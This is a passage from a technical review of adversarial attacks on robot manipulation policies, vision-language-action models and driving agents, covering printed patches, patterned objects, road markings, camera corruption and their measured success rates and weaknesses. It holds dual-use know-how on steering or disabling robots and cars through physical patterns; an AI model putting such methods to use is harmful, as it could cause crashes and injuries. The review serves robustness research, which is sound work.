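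With white-box access, DURA's reported attack success rate in simulation was 100% for both OpenVLA and π0-FAST. With black-box access, it was 100% for π0-FAST and 86.0% for OpenVLA, or 79.3% when the attackers made the patch using real-robot data. These rates count every unfinished task as a successful attack, whether or not the robot did what the attacker wanted. OpenVLA failed 23.5% of tasks with no patch and 39.5% with an unoptimized one.

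A second measure, attack precision, is much more informative about steering because it gives the share of steps in a run on which the robot's action matched the target. For OpenVLA, it averaged 82.0% with white-box access and 67.3% with black-box access, so even the stronger attack failed to produce the target action on nearly a fifth of the steps. Without a patch, the policy matched the target 25.0% of the time. Freezing makes the robot stop at the wrong moment, but the robot often stops anyway, so freezing adds little to the movements an attacker is known to be able to produce.

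Han and colleagues also printed a patch and tested it with a real Franka arm putting a slice of bread in a basket. The arm stopped when the patch came into view, resumed when someone removed it and stopped again when it returned. In another run, the arm wrongly moved forward. These runs show that the effect is possible outside simulation, but not how reliable it is, because they report no trial counts for the physical arm.

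### How much an attacker can reach, and for how long

None of these experiments mapped the reachable set. Jin and colleagues targeted one direction of one wrist joint in each task, Yin and colleagues targeted four directions on a plane, and Han and colleagues targeted two constant actions. An arm policy usually outputs seven numbers, so testing every combination of just three values for each would require 3⁷ = 2,187 targets per scene.

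Attackers also often seem to fall well short of the extremes. Wang, Han and colleagues' patches were meant to push OpenVLA to its farthest permitted action, but on average they produced only 17.9% of the largest possible error. *BadWAM* (2026), which attacks policies called world-action models, reports that failed runs built up much larger total deviations than successful ones, and that failures often came from gradual drift rather than a single bad action.

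Steering a robot through a whole task is harder because the attack has to keep working as the scene changes. An attack with an independent 98% chance of keeping control at each step would last for 50 steps only 36% of the time. *AttackVLA* (November 2025) still described attacks that steer a VLA through a long sequence of chosen actions as largely unexplored.

*TRAP* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) attacked VLAs that produce an intermediate plan, such as a box around the object to grasp, before they act. In a physical test, attackers who had the model's weights placed a printed patch on the table, aiming to make a robot arm pick up a knife when the user had asked for a carrot. The patch corrupted the plan for at least one step in 13 of 15 trials, but the arm completed the attacker's task in only five.

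In *Enhancing Visual Task-Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models via Closed-Loop Optimization*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain one reason for this. Attackers usually optimize a perturbation to reproduce the actions from a recorded run of the target task. But once the attack begins, the robot reaches positions the recording doesn't cover, where the recorded actions may be wrong. In one scene, three perturbations matched the recorded actions more closely than a fourth, but only the fourth made the robot complete the attacker's task.

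Their remedy resembles the training method DAgger. They run the robot under attack, and then use the same policy with a clean image and the attacker's instruction to work out what it should do from the positions it reached. They compared this with the usual method on five VLAs, using a universal perturbation with a budget of 8/255:

| Simulated layouts | Recorded actions | Updated during attacked runs |
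|---|---|---|
| Used to make the perturbation | 46.9% | 85.2% |
| New | 43.2% | 75.9% |

The percentages are the share of runs in which the robot completed the attacker's task while still receiving the user's instruction. Random noise of the same size almost never had this effect, so the attack determined the outcome. With a printed patch and a real arm, the updated method made the robot pick up a watch instead of a toy bee in eight of 15 trials, compared with four for the usual method. Both methods require white-box access. When Ye and colleagues applied simulated patches to a variant of the model they had attacked, the robot completed the attacker's task in at most 12% of runs.

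This attack can guide the robot through a whole task because the policy has already learned to do it. The robot might turn on a stove when the user asked it to move an object, which is a serious failure, but it learned both tasks from demonstrations. Puthumanaillam and colleagues tested text attacks that likewise steered the robot only toward tasks the policy could complete when asked directly. These attacks changed an average of only 3.4 characters in the instruction, and the robot's actions stayed close to those of the attacker's task for most of the run.

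In the remote-control experiments, the robot went further beyond the demonstrations while a person corrected it. None of these studies shows an image attack that makes an arm, with no one steering it, complete a task it never learned.

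## Printed patches and textured objects in the robot's workspace

An attacker who can't alter the camera signal can still place an object in the camera's view. On physical robots, printed patches and patterned objects have lowered success rates by 26 to 60 percentage points. None of those experiments included an ordinary printed card or a plain object for comparison, and in simulation a random pattern can do about half the damage of an optimized one.

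### From the camera image to the tabletop

A printed pattern covers only part of the image, and the attacker usually can't change it while the robot is running, but its appearance on camera still varies. A flat patch turned by an angle φ away from the camera fills roughly cos φ of the area it would fill face-on, which is half at 60 degrees and 17% at 80 degrees. Fine details blur together from farther away, the printer and room lighting shift the colors, and the arm may pass in front of the patch. If the robot has one camera over the table and another on its wrist, the same print appears at a different size and shape in each image.

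With a moving camera, a wrong movement can also take the pattern out of view and let the policy recover.

Attackers deal with the changes in appearance by optimizing over random transformations, a method known as expectation over transformation. Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Obey the Patch*, state the goal in general form. With the cloning loss as the quantity to maximize, it becomes

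$$\max_{\mathrm{area}(\delta)<\rho}\;\mathbb{E}_{(o,a),\;T}\Big[\mathcal{L}\big(\pi_\theta(P(o,\delta,T)),\,a\big)\Big]$$

Here δ is the pattern, ρ is the largest area it may cover, and *T* is a random change of position, rotation or skew. The function *P* renders the transformed pattern into the camera image *o*. Each update samples new transformations and changes the pattern in the direction that raises the average loss. If one pattern raises the loss by 10 at one of ten viewing angles and has no effect at the others, while a second raises it by 3 at every angle, their average increases are 1 and 3, so the second is better under this objective.

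The average helps only with the changes the attacker includes. Wang and colleagues, for example, randomly skewed and rotated their patches but didn't vary the lighting.

### Patches against OpenVLA

Wang and colleagues' patches for OpenVLA had three objectives. Two were meant to disrupt the robot's behavior, either by pushing the action toward the farthest permitted value or by turning the gripper's movement away from the correct direction. The third was meant to steer the robot by holding part of the action at a chosen value, which was zero in the experiments.

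In the simulated runs described earlier, the farthest-action patch for the arm's position made every run fail, while random noise raised the failure rate by only about five percentage points. Almost all of the increase in failures therefore came from optimizing the patch.

Another set of results in the study is labeled "physical" because the patches were made from recordings of real robots, but the robot in those runs was also simulated. Most of these patches did less damage than the ones made from simulated data. The direction patch, for example, caused a failure rate of 70.7% instead of 89.7%, but the farthest-action patch for the arm's position still made every run fail.

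In the physical robot test, the team ran 100 trials of grasping, placing and manipulating objects with a UR10e arm and a fixed webcam. The farthest-action patch had an attack success rate of just over 43%. Elsewhere they describe this figure as a rise in the failure rate, but they don't report how often the arm failed without a patch, so some of those failures might have happened anyway.

Wang and colleagues don't explain why the patch did so much worse on the real arm. Using real training images is probably not the main reason, since patches made from such images still worked in simulation. But the simulated patches were drawn directly into the camera image, at spots chosen to avoid covering the robot or the objects. A printed patch also has to work despite glare, shadows and inaccurate colors.

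Lu and colleagues offer further reasons for this kind of gap. Real scenes have more clutter, noise and motion blur, and stronger perspective distortion. A real robot's motion smoothing and mechanical redundancy can also partly compensate for a wrong command. These explanations are reasonable, but Lu and colleagues didn't test them separately.

### Patches for models the attacker doesn't have

*Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Xu, Koh and colleagues, 2025) presents EDPA, an attack that needs only the weights of OpenVLA's encoders, whereas Wang and colleagues needed all of the model's weights. EDPA moves the model's internal representation of the image away from that of the clean image and disturbs the match between the image and the instruction. Because it ignores the robot's actions, the attacker doesn't have to know what kind of arm the model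 controls.

These are average failure rates over the four groups of simulated tasks in LIBERO, the benchmark that Wang and colleagues also used:

| Policy | No patch | Random patch | EDPA patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 25.3% | 46.7% | 100% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 2.8% | 14.3% | 64.8% |
| π0 | 14.7% | 19.4% | 46.1% |

(OpenVLA-OFT is a version of OpenVLA with a better fine-tuning method and, in these tests, a second camera on the wrist.)

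"Model-agnostic" here means that the same method works on different models. Xu and colleagues made new patches for each policy with that policy's own encoder, so the table says nothing about transfer. They also gave the two-camera policies a separate patch for each camera, because they couldn't work out how a single patch would look from both. No single print on a table would produce that pair of images. (They also retrained OpenVLA's encoder to resist patches, with partial success.)

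Many of the optimized patches look like parts of a robot arm. Wang and colleagues noticed this first and suggested that the models had learned from too few robots and camera angles. Xu and colleagues think the encoders rely too heavily on the arm's appearance, since the arm is in nearly every training image. If they are right, these patches exploit something a person can see, unlike the hidden patterns in the classifier experiments, although an operator would not mistake a flat picture for the arm.

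Lu and colleagues tested transfer directly. They made patches with OpenVLA and applied them to other policies without using any information about those policies. Their method, UPA-RFAS, also shifts the internal representation, on the theory that different VLAs represent images in related ways. When they fitted a linear map from one model's image features to another's, it explained about 65% of the variation. If the map holds, then

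$$\|\Delta g\|_2\;\ge\;\sigma_{\min}\,\|\Delta z\|_2-\varepsilon$$

where Δ*z* is the shift that the patch causes in the attacker's model and Δ*g* is the resulting shift in the target. The number σₘᵢₙ is the smallest factor by which the map stretches any direction, and ε bounds the part of the change that the map misses. A large shift in one model therefore guarantees a shift in the other, but only if σₘᵢₙ is well above zero. Lu and colleagues don't report its value, and a map that explains 65% of the variation could flatten some directions completely. The bound makes transfer plausible without guaranteeing it.

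Patches transferred very well between closely related models. A patch made from simulated data lowered the success rate of an OpenVLA-OFT model from 98.25% to 5.75%, and one made from recordings of real robots lowered it to 40.25%. Patches made with the best of the older objectives from Wang and colleagues lowered it to 41.25% and 65%, respectively.

Against π0, which has a different architecture and training data, the patch made from simulated data lowered success only from 92% to 86%. With the patches made using the older objectives, success stayed between 88.5% and 92%. These transfer tests included no random patch, so part of the small drop could come from having any bright square in view.

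Most of the transfer seems to come from the shift in representation. In one test, the target succeeded in 61.5% of runs against the complete method and 85.75% without the part that shifts the representation. Another part imitates a more robust model by making the patch work despite small image changes that counteract it. Removing that part changed the success rate to 62.25%, a difference well within chance for 400 runs.

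Patch size mattered much more. Enlarging the patch from about 5% to 10% of the image lowered the success rate from 61.5% to 20.75%. A result for a "small" patch is therefore hard to interpret without the actual size.

### Patches made from the start of a run

The attacks described so far use recordings of complete runs. *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the attacker sees only the beginning of a run. The attacker places the patch where the model's attention is strongest. Its pattern draws attention away from the objects named in the instruction and pushes the arm toward a sharp turn. The patch then stays the same for the rest of the run.

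With only the first 30 steps to work from, this attack had an average success rate of 81.0% against OpenVLA in simulation, compared with 55% to 59% for the three older objectives. With only 10 steps, the new attack's average fell to 58.7%.

The rates are hard to compare with other studies. The team defines attack success as the share of runs that fail. OpenVLA fails at nearly half of the long tasks without any patch, yet one of the older objectives scored only 12% on them with 10 steps, so the calculation may leave out runs that would have failed anyway.

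The paper calls its attack grey-box, but the attacker needs the model's attention maps and gradients, which normally require access to the weights. Making a patch takes about 50 seconds on a data-center graphics processor, and the longest simulated tasks last at most 87 seconds at OpenVLA's usual speed of about six actions a second. That leaves little time to print and place the patch during the same run, so watching one run and attacking the next would be more practical.

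### Objects for moving cameras

A wrist camera's angle and distance change constantly, which makes it hard for a flat patch to work. In *Beyond the Patch*, Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026) put the pattern on a three-dimensional object instead. In their simulation, a policy had to guide a gripper to a soup can, and a patterned mustard bottle was meant to draw the gripper away from it and toward the bottle. The policy was trained with reinforcement learning rather than cloning, but its encoder was a ResNet-18, as in the robomimic experiments.

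When the camera was within 10 degrees of face-on, the bottle attracted the gripper in 78% of runs, and a flat pattern made by the same procedure did so in 73%. Beyond 70 degrees, the rates were 34.2% for the bottle and 10.6% for the flat pattern. The bottle's advantage therefore came mainly from oblique views, where the flat pattern is barely visible.

Whether the pattern disrupted the policy or steered it mattered even more. A disruptive pattern on the bottle made only 15.2% of runs fail, because the bottle often left the camera's view and the policy recovered. A pattern that steered the gripper toward the bottle made 81.8% fail, because the bottle stayed in view as the gripper kept approaching it.

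Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities*, made a patterned ball with a 3 cm radius to disrupt π0 and RDT (a large diffusion-based VLA), two policies that control a pair of arms. They ran both policies repeatedly to see which patterns did more harm, without using the policies' weights. The robot had one overhead camera and one on each wrist. On the easier version of the simulated tasks, π0's success rate dropped by 39.9 percentage points when all three cameras could see the ball, 31.2 when two could and 18.6 when only one could.

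These results suggest that an extra camera helps mainly when the attacker's object is out of its view, which qualifies Xu and colleagues' suspicion that extra cameras make a policy more robust. The wrist cameras were more vulnerable than the overhead one. π0's success rate dropped by 21.3 points when only the wrist cameras saw the ball and by 14.9 points when only the overhead camera did.

### How much harm does any patch do?

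Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *One Patch, Many Policies*, put a dinner-plate-sized patch on the table under the object the robot has to pick up. They optimize the patch to change the policy's last internal representation before it produces an action. During optimization, they add the patch to both cameras' images with the correct perspective and hide the parts that the objects and the arm would cover.

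They made the patch with FastWAM, a world-action model, which is a robot policy that also learns to predict how a scene will change. They then applied it unchanged to four other policies. The success rates below come from 400 simulated runs per policy and condition. They tested two versions of the patch, and the table shows the one that did more damage to FastWAM.

| Policy | No patch | Random patch | Optimized patch |
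|---|---|---|---|
| FastWAM | 95.5% | 62.25% | 32.5% |
| LaWAM | 99.0% | 92.25% | 36.75% |
| Cosmos Policy | 98.5% | 86.0% | 38.75% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.25% | 87.5% | 50.0% |
| π0 | 93.0% | 76.25% | 26.0% |

The optimized patch lowers FastWAM's score by 63 points, but a random pattern of the same size in the same place (middle column) accounts for 33.25 points, slightly more than half of that drop. Only the remaining 29.75 points are evidence that the optimization found something harmful. The random pattern probably does so much damage because it replaces the familiar tabletop around the object, which is ordinary distribution shift.

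The comparison also changes which policy looks most vulnerable to the optimized pattern. The gap between the random and optimized patches is smaller for FastWAM than for the other four policies, even though FastWAM should suffer most because it is the only one whose weights the attacker used. The gap is 55.5 points for LaWAM and 50.25 for π0. This is strong evidence of transfer, and for π0 it is much stronger than the drop from 92% to 86% that Lu and colleagues reported.

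Averages can hide even larger differences between tasks. On tasks that vary the type of object, FastWAM succeeded in 69% of runs with the random patch and 8% with the optimized one. On tasks that vary the layout, the rates were 55% and 49%. With 100 runs each, this 6-point difference has a standard error of about 7 points, so it could easily be due to chance. FastWAM succeeded in 58% of the layout runs with the other version of the optimized patch, which made that version slightly less effective as an attack than the random patch.

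A patch's placement can matter more than its pattern. When Liu and colleagues moved the optimized patch to each of three fixed spots on the table, FastWAM's success rate was between 73.25% and 85.75%, higher than the 62.25% with a random patch under the object. The pattern mattered more for LaWAM, which still had a 92.25% success rate with a random patch under the object.

For the same reason, a control from one study can't replace a missing control in another. With a random patch, OpenVLA's average failure rate was 28.3% in Wang and colleagues' experiments and 46.7% in Xu and colleagues', although its failure rate without a patch was about the same in both studies.

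Liu and colleagues also tested whether the attacker can choose which object the robot mishandles. In six tasks that involved moving two objects, they put the patch under the second. Across the five policies, the robot completed 7 of 300 runs, and in about 90% of the failures it had handled the first object correctly. The attacker can evidently choose where the task goes wrong. But this test did not include a random patch for comparison, and FastWAM failed at more than half of the long tasks even with a random patch, so a random patch might give the attacker much the same choice.

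Other attacks put the pattern on an object's surface. Liu and colleagues cite two from 2026, Tex3D and UniTexture, and point out that such a texture depends on the object's shape, whereas the attacker can place the same flat patch under any object.

### Trials with physical robots

Only a few experiments report how often a physical robot succeeded both with and without the attacker's pattern:

| Pattern and task | Policy | Without it | With it |
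|---|---|---|---|
| Patch from the start of a run, putting a bottle in a pot | OpenVLA | 72% | 12% |
| Patch from the start of a run, moving a toy tiger | OpenVLA | 58% | 8% |
| Patterned ball, five tasks | π0 | 60.2% | 28.4% |
| Patterned ball, five tasks | RDT | 43.2% | 17.6% |

With 50 trials per condition, the drops in the OpenVLA results are far too large to be chance. The patch was on a stand facing a fixed overhead camera, which avoided most problems with angle and distance. The team didn't test an unoptimized print of the same size in the same place, so the results show that a card in the workspace can ruin a task, but not how much its pattern contributed.

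Yang and colleagues' robot trials have the same gap, because they didn't include a plain ball. The harder version of their simulated tasks adds irrelevant objects and random lighting and materials, and these changes alone lowered π0's success rate from 75.1% to 35.4%. A plain ball might well have caused some of the failures on the real robot. They also don't say how many trials they ran on the real robot.

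The other physical evidence of disruption is more limited. Lu and colleagues' printed patch made a robot fail every trial on three tasks, but they ran only a few trials and give no success rate without the patch. Liu and colleagues report that their printed patches also disrupted a real robot, but the rates in their table for five policies all come from simulation. EDPA has been tested only in simulation.

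A random control matters less when an attack is meant to steer the robot, because an ordinary card is unlikely to cause the specific action the attacker chose, such as picking up the watch instead of the toy bee in the redirection trials described earlier. Lee and colleagues tested patterned cubes and cylinders using a Fetch robot with a wrist camera, running 30 trials for each of four combinations of object and setting. The gripper went to the patterned object instead of its goal in 50% to 73% of trials, compared with 72% to 76% in simulation.

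A person asked to reach for a soup can would not reach for a brightly patterned cube instead, so these failures are fairly clear scene mismatches. They were less common in harder conditions. The gripper went to the patterned object in 33% to 37% of trials when the lighting kept changing, and in 37% to 43% when other things partly hid the object.

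## Attacks on driving policies

In simulators, researchers have made cars driven by learned policies stop on clear roads, leave their lanes and crash. Whether an attack has these effects depends heavily on the software between the network and the wheels, which in some agents completely cancelled the steering error the attack caused. The best-known attack on real driving software targeted a lane detector, not a cloned policy.

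### Lines painted on a simulated road

In *Simple Physical Adversarial Examples against End-to-End Autonomous Driving Models*, Boloor, He and colleagues (2019) painted black lines on roads in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. Their main target was a network that comes with the simulator and learned to drive by imitating recorded human driving in CARLA. It takes a camera image, the car's speed and a command such as "turn left", and outputs steering, throttle and brake.

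They also attacked a network trained by reinforcement learning, without human drivers. It was easier to disrupt than the imitation network, and some patterns worked on both, so the weakness isn't limited to imitation learning. They tested only one network of each kind, so we can't conclude much more from the comparison.

A few numbers describe each pattern: the position and angle of a line and, for a parallel pair, the gap between them. At first the team simply tried a grid of combinations. For two lines at independent angles, the grid grows to 12,960 patterns, and each simulated drive takes 20 to 40 seconds, so a full search would need three to six days. (The team's own estimate is 45 days, which doesn't fit those figures.)

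In a longer follow-up, *Attacking Vision-based Perception in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Models*, Boloor, Garimella and colleagues (2019) therefore used Bayesian optimization. They ran 400 random patterns and fitted a statistical model that predicts the damage *f*(δ) from a pattern δ it hasn't tried. They then ran 600 more, each time choosing the pattern with the largest expected improvement over the best result so far, *y*ₘₐₓ:

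$$u(\delta)=\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\;f(\delta)-y_{\max})\big]$$

This needs no gradients, only the ability to run the simulator many times.

The measure of damage turned out to matter a great deal. An obvious choice is the sum of the steering angles while the lines are in view, since a car that keeps steering left should end up on the left. But suppose the car swerves right at 0.3 for ten frames and then corrects at −0.3 for ten. The sum is zero, the same as for a car that never swerved. The team got much better results by adding up the absolute differences from an unattacked drive:

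$$f(\delta)=\sum_t\big|\theta_t^{\,\delta}-\theta_t^{\,0}\big|$$

where θ is the steering angle at frame *t*, with and without the lines. In the example this gives 6. These are the results for the imitation-trained network over 600 runs per condition:

| Scene | Stayed in lane (steering sum) | Stayed in lane (absolute difference) | Collided (absolute difference) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left turn | 18.2% | 0.2% | 0% |
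| Straight road | 99.0% | 22.7% | 7.5% |
| Right turn | 72.2% | 0% | 95.2% |

Straight driving looks almost immune with the steering sum, but with the better measure the car left its lane in more than three-quarters of the runs. A weak attack made diffusion policies look robust in the same way. The optimizer concentrates on patterns like those that have already worked, so the percentages aren't the odds that a random pair of lines causes a crash.

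Turns were still clearly more dangerous than straight roads, and right turns were the worst. This was partly because the network could recover on a straight road, since its training had included random shifts of the car's starting position. A car that fails to steer also runs off a curve but stays on a straight road.

For right turns, Boloor and colleagues traced the network's strongest internal responses to the parts of the image that caused them. On a clean right turn, the network followed the double yellow line and steered right, at +0.58. With two black lines painted on the road, it responded mainly to those lines and steered left, at −0.18. This resembled its response on an ordinary left turn, where it detects the curb and steers at −0.24. The researchers suspect that the network treated the painted lines as a curb.

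If so, this is a clear scene mismatch but not a new action, since the car steered roughly as its demonstrators did beside a real curb. This interpretation rests on only one frame from each situation, though, and the team didn't test the assumption that few human drivers would be confused.

Other attacks were meant to steer the car at a three-way junction. An attack succeeded only if the car took the attacker's exit without leaving its lane or hitting anything, so a hijacked car made a normal maneuver that contradicted its command. The success rate was 25.9% for changing a right turn into driving straight, 14.8% for changing straight driving into a right turn, and zero for changing straight driving into a left turn. These low rates aren't very reassuring, since an attacker needs only one pattern that works.

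### Road patches against openpilot

Openpilot is comma.ai's open-source driver-assistance software. Owners install it with a dashboard camera, and it steers and controls speed while the driver watches the road. In *Security of Deep Learning based Lane Keeping System under Physical-World Adversarial Attack*, Sato, Shen and colleagues (2020) designed a gray patch, 3.6 meters wide and 36 meters long, that looks like a dirty road repair and leaves the lane lines visible.

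Their early tests covered three highway scenes. The car had to move 0.745 meters sideways to leave its lane, which took 0.9 seconds at 126 km/h, 1.0 second at 105 km/h and 1.3 seconds at 72 km/h. They cite an average driver reaction time of 2.3 seconds, so a typical driver who started to react when the car began to drift would be too late.

The fuller study, *Dirty Road Can Attack*, extended this to 80 scenarios based on recorded drives. The attack succeeded in at least 97.5% of them, in about 0.9 seconds on average, whereas the study assumes a driver takes 2.5 seconds to react. The success rate was 100% with a 36-meter patch but 66% with a 12-meter one. A plain white line within the same area, placed in the best position found by exhaustive search, succeeded in 54% of scenarios at the longer length and 2.5% at the shorter. Simple painted lines were evidently much less effective here than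 in CARLA.

These attacks targeted a network that detected lane lines, not a cloned policy. Separate software fitted curves to the lines, planned a path down the middle and computed the steering needed to follow it. Because the network had never learned to predict a driver's steering, the results apply to cloned policies only by analogy. The analogy is fair in some respects, since both kinds of network learn from camera images and both kinds of car change their own view as they move. But a false lane line is an error of perception, and the rest of the software responded to it correctly.

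The researchers also tested the physical attack in separate parts, and never drove a real car over a real patch. In one test, they printed a road and patch at one-twelfth scale and pointed the real openpilot camera at them. The software issued a steering command of 24.5 degrees to the left, close to the 23.4 degrees they had designed for. In another, on a real Toyota Camry, they fed the effect of the attack directly into the software as false lane-detection output, and the car hit cardboard boxes beside its lane in all ten trials.

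### How comma.ai trains openpilot now

Openpilot has since moved much closer to a cloned policy. In its release notes for *openpilot 0.11*, comma.ai dates the change to 2021, when it began shipping models trained end to end, without lane lines or hand-coded features. Those models learned in a simulator where their own steering changed what they saw next. In 2025, version 0.10 introduced a world model, a network that predicts driving video, to supervise the training. With version 0.11, comma.ai trains the models entirely inside such a learned simulation.

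Comma.ai's training still uses human driving as the standard of correct behavior, but it differs from plain cloning because the model acts during training and receives corrections for the situations it gets itself into, much as in DAgger. Comma.ai also adds simulated physical disturbances, which should help the car return to its lane after being pushed off course. These disturbances affect the car's motion and aren't adversarial changes to the image, so they don't show that the model would resist an adversarial patch.

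The available tests of newer versions leave the main question open. *Runtime Stealthy Perception Attacks against DNN-based Adaptive Cruise Control Systems* (2023) targets openpilot's perception of the car ahead, which affects speed but not steering. *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) also targets perception of the car ahead, but in recorded video. Its strongest attack caused an average distance error of nearly 30 meters at close range and about 6 to 7 meters farther away. An error that large at close range could easily matter to a cruise control, but the recorded car couldn't brake or speed up in response.

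Only one of these studies deals with steering in a closed loop. In *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*, Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025) ran openpilot 0.9.7 in a simulator and changed the network's outputs directly, including the target curvature of the car's path, without showing it any patches. They took the sizes of these changes from earlier attacks, some of them on the old lane detector. This is a sensible way to study what happens after a patch has worked, but it doesn't show that a patch would work on the newer network. There seems to be no published test of whether a printed patch can steer a model from version 0.10 or later.

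### From a wrong steering angle to a crash

Many attacks on driving networks use only recorded images. The experimenter perturbs each frame, runs the network and compares its steering with the correct angle. *UniAda* (2026), for example, describes a universal perturbation that caused a steering error above 3.5 degrees on 96.3% of images. This is strong evidence that the network is sensitive to the perturbation, but it doesn't show that a car would crash.

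A steering error needs time to move a car. For a car traveling at speed *v* with a distance *L* between its axles, holding the front wheels at a wrong angle φ for a short time *t* moves it sideways by about

$$y\approx\frac{v^2\tan\varphi}{2L}\,t^2$$

At 54 km/h, a steering error of 3.5 degrees at the front wheels moves a car with a 2.7-meter wheelbase 6 millimeters sideways after 0.05 seconds and 2.5 meters after one second. The same error can therefore be trivial or disastrous, depending on how long it lasts. If the error is to the left in one frame and to the right in the next, most of it cancels, but a test on recorded images counts both frames as successful attacks.

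Many cars also limit how fast the steering can change. In the openpilot version attacked in *Dirty Road Can Attack*, the limit was 0.25 degrees every hundredth of a second. Even if one attacked frame caused a 90-degree steering command, the steering could turn by only 1.25 degrees before the next camera frame arrived. At 72 km/h, one such frame would shift the car by at most 0.3 millimeters. The attack therefore had to keep working over a long series of frames, each showing the road from a position that the attack had altered.

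A recording can't show how a steering error changes what the camera sees next, because each frame shows the road as the original driver saw it, however badly the network has just steered. In a moving car, the drift might carry the pattern out of view or give the policy a chance to correct itself, as the imitation-trained network in CARLA did on straight roads. Recordings can also understate the danger, because they leave out how a policy's errors compound. Whether an error causes a collision also depends on what is beside the car at the time.

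### When a GPS rule overrules the network

The CARLA Leaderboard was a public competition in which teams submitted complete driving agents, including everything that handles the network's output. In *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, Wong, Li and colleagues (2025) attacked three of these agents, TCP, NEAT and Rails, without changing their code. *Learning to drive from a world on rails* (Chen, Koltun and Krähenbühl, 2021) describes how Rails learned from driving logs. Its training targets were computed values of possible actions rather than the actions a driver took, so it isn't strictly a cloned policy.

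The attacker had the weights of the image network and could place one fixed patch in the scene. The patch appeared inside the simulator, so its size and angle changed as the car approached. The attacker couldn't alter GPS readings and didn't know about the rest of the agent. The attacker tried to make the car stop or cross into the opposite lane on a straight road, or miss a right-hand bend.

The attack meant to stop the car worked on all three agents, and they failed to complete their routes. With TCP, neither a patch of random noise nor an optimized patch that ignored how the simulator's lighting changes colors stopped the car. Three repetitions gave the same result. Stopping is an ordinary action, but this is a scene mismatch because a competent driver wouldn't stop on a clear road because of a patch on its surface.

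The steering attack failed at first. TCP's network predicts waypoints, a series of positions that the car should pass through. On the straight road, the patch made the waypoints point left, but the car kept going straight because TCP also receives GPS positions along its route. If the waypoints point too far away from the next GPS position, a rule discards them and steers toward that position instead. When Wong and colleagues switched this rule off, the same attack pushed the car out of its lane. They estimate that the rule alone makes steering attacks on TCP impossible in at least 30% of locations in the simulated town.

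NEAT has a similar rule, but the attack on the bend failed even without it. The final steering command stayed close to normal, although the patch made the network predict a weaker right turn. The team thinks this was probably because of the PID controller, which computes steering from the current error, its accumulated total and its rate of change. But when they disabled the rule and replaced the network's prediction with a constant wrong angle, the controller passed the command on and the car left its lane. The patch's effect may have been too weak or too brief.

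The team reports lane infractions and route failures but not driving scores, and it tested only two locations. It also reports no steering outcome for Rails. That would have been a useful comparison because Rails sends its network's commands directly to the car and has no GPS rule.

The TCP result still clearly shows that an attack can succeed against a network and fail against the car. But the rule protects against only some errors. It compares directions, so it may miss an attack that stops the car while it is pointing the right way. An attacker who knew the rule could also aim for an error just small enough to escape it, though this experiment didn't test that.

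### Corrupted camera signals

*AD²* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) tested two stronger Leaderboard agents, TransFuser and InterFuser, which combine cameras with lidar (a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses). The attacks corrupted only the camera images, not the data from lidar, GPS or other sensors. One attack simulated the blur that sound waves can cause by shaking a camera's image stabilizer. Another simulated electromagnetic interference, which adds colored strips to the image. The third, with a perturbation budget of 4 or 8 brightness levels, added faint "ghost objects" designed to make object detectors report things that aren't there.

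None of these attacks used the driving agents' weights, and only the ghost objects involved optimizing against any neural network. The blur and the interference are closer to severe sensor faults than to adversarial perturbations in the usual sense.

The driving score multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a penalty for each infraction:

$$\mathrm{DS}=R\times\prod_j p_j$$

A collision with another vehicle multiplies the score by 0.6, a collision with a pedestrian by 0.5, and running a red light by 0.7. A car that finishes its route after hitting two vehicles therefore scores 100 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 36. The simulator ran at 20 frames a second, and the team attacked every frame, every fourth or every eleventh. These are some of the scores:

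| Camera attack | TransFuser | InterFuser |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 74.2 |
| Blur, every frame | 0.13 | 1.5 |
| Blur, every 4th frame | 18.0 | 26.1 |
| Blur, every 11th frame | 36.0 | 70.0 |
| Ghost objects (budget 4), every frame | 23.4 | 70.0 |
| Ghost objects (budget 4), every 4th frame | 1.1 | 70.0 |
| Ghost objects (budget 8), every frame | 5.4 | 50.0 |
| Strong interference, every frame | 0.26 | 60.0 |
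| Strong interference, every 4th frame | 100 | 12.6 |

Continuous blur kept both agents from finishing the route. TransFuser had 11 collisions and ran three red lights before it got stuck about two-thirds of the way along. InterFuser covered only 9% of the route, and nearly half of its driving was outside its lane.

The rest of the table is much harder to interpret, because many of the differences could be chance. TransFuser did far worse when ghost objects appeared in every fourth frame than when they appeared in every frame, and it drove perfectly under strong interference in every fourth frame. All the scores come from a single 1,130-meter route, apparently with one run per condition. The simulated traffic reacts to small changes in the car's behavior, and one collision with a vehicle removes 40% of the score.

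The score also may not show how a policy failed. TransFuser's 0.26 under continuous interference looks as bad as its 0.13 under blur, but under interference it had no penalized infractions. The car got stuck after covering about 0.25% of the route.

Sahu and colleagues credit InterFuser's smaller losses to its safety controller, which applies fixed constraints before it issues steering, throttle and brake commands. This is plausible, but the two agents differ in many other ways, and the team didn't run InterFuser with the controller removed. The controller's caution also had a cost. Without any attack, InterFuser made so many unnecessary stops that it ran out of time with a quarter of the route left, which explains its baseline of 74.2. Some "attacked" runs scored higher only because the car happened to finish. (The paper also presents a detector for these attacks.)

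### Adversarial flow matching

Zeng, He and colleagues (2026) use a generative model to make subtler changes to the image. In *Adversarial Flow Matching for Imperceptible Attacks on End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, they encode a camera image, alter the encoding and the process that decodes it, and search for a natural-looking result that shifts the driving network's internal features as far as possible. They call the attack grey-box, but it uses gradients from the network's image-processing part, so in practice the attacker needs that part's weights.

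The attacks targeted TransFuser and SimLingo, a vision-language-action model for driving. Both learned by imitating rule-based programs that had privileged information about the simulated traffic. The experiments can therefore show a clone departing from those programs, but not from recorded human driving.

On recorded frames, the predicted path under attack hit something, left the road or strayed too far from the lane in 69% to 88% of cases. In a closed loop, the team tested only SimLingo, on ten routes, and attacked one frame in ten. Route completion, which they reported instead of driving scores, fell from 100% to 17.3%, with an average of 1.5 collisions per route.

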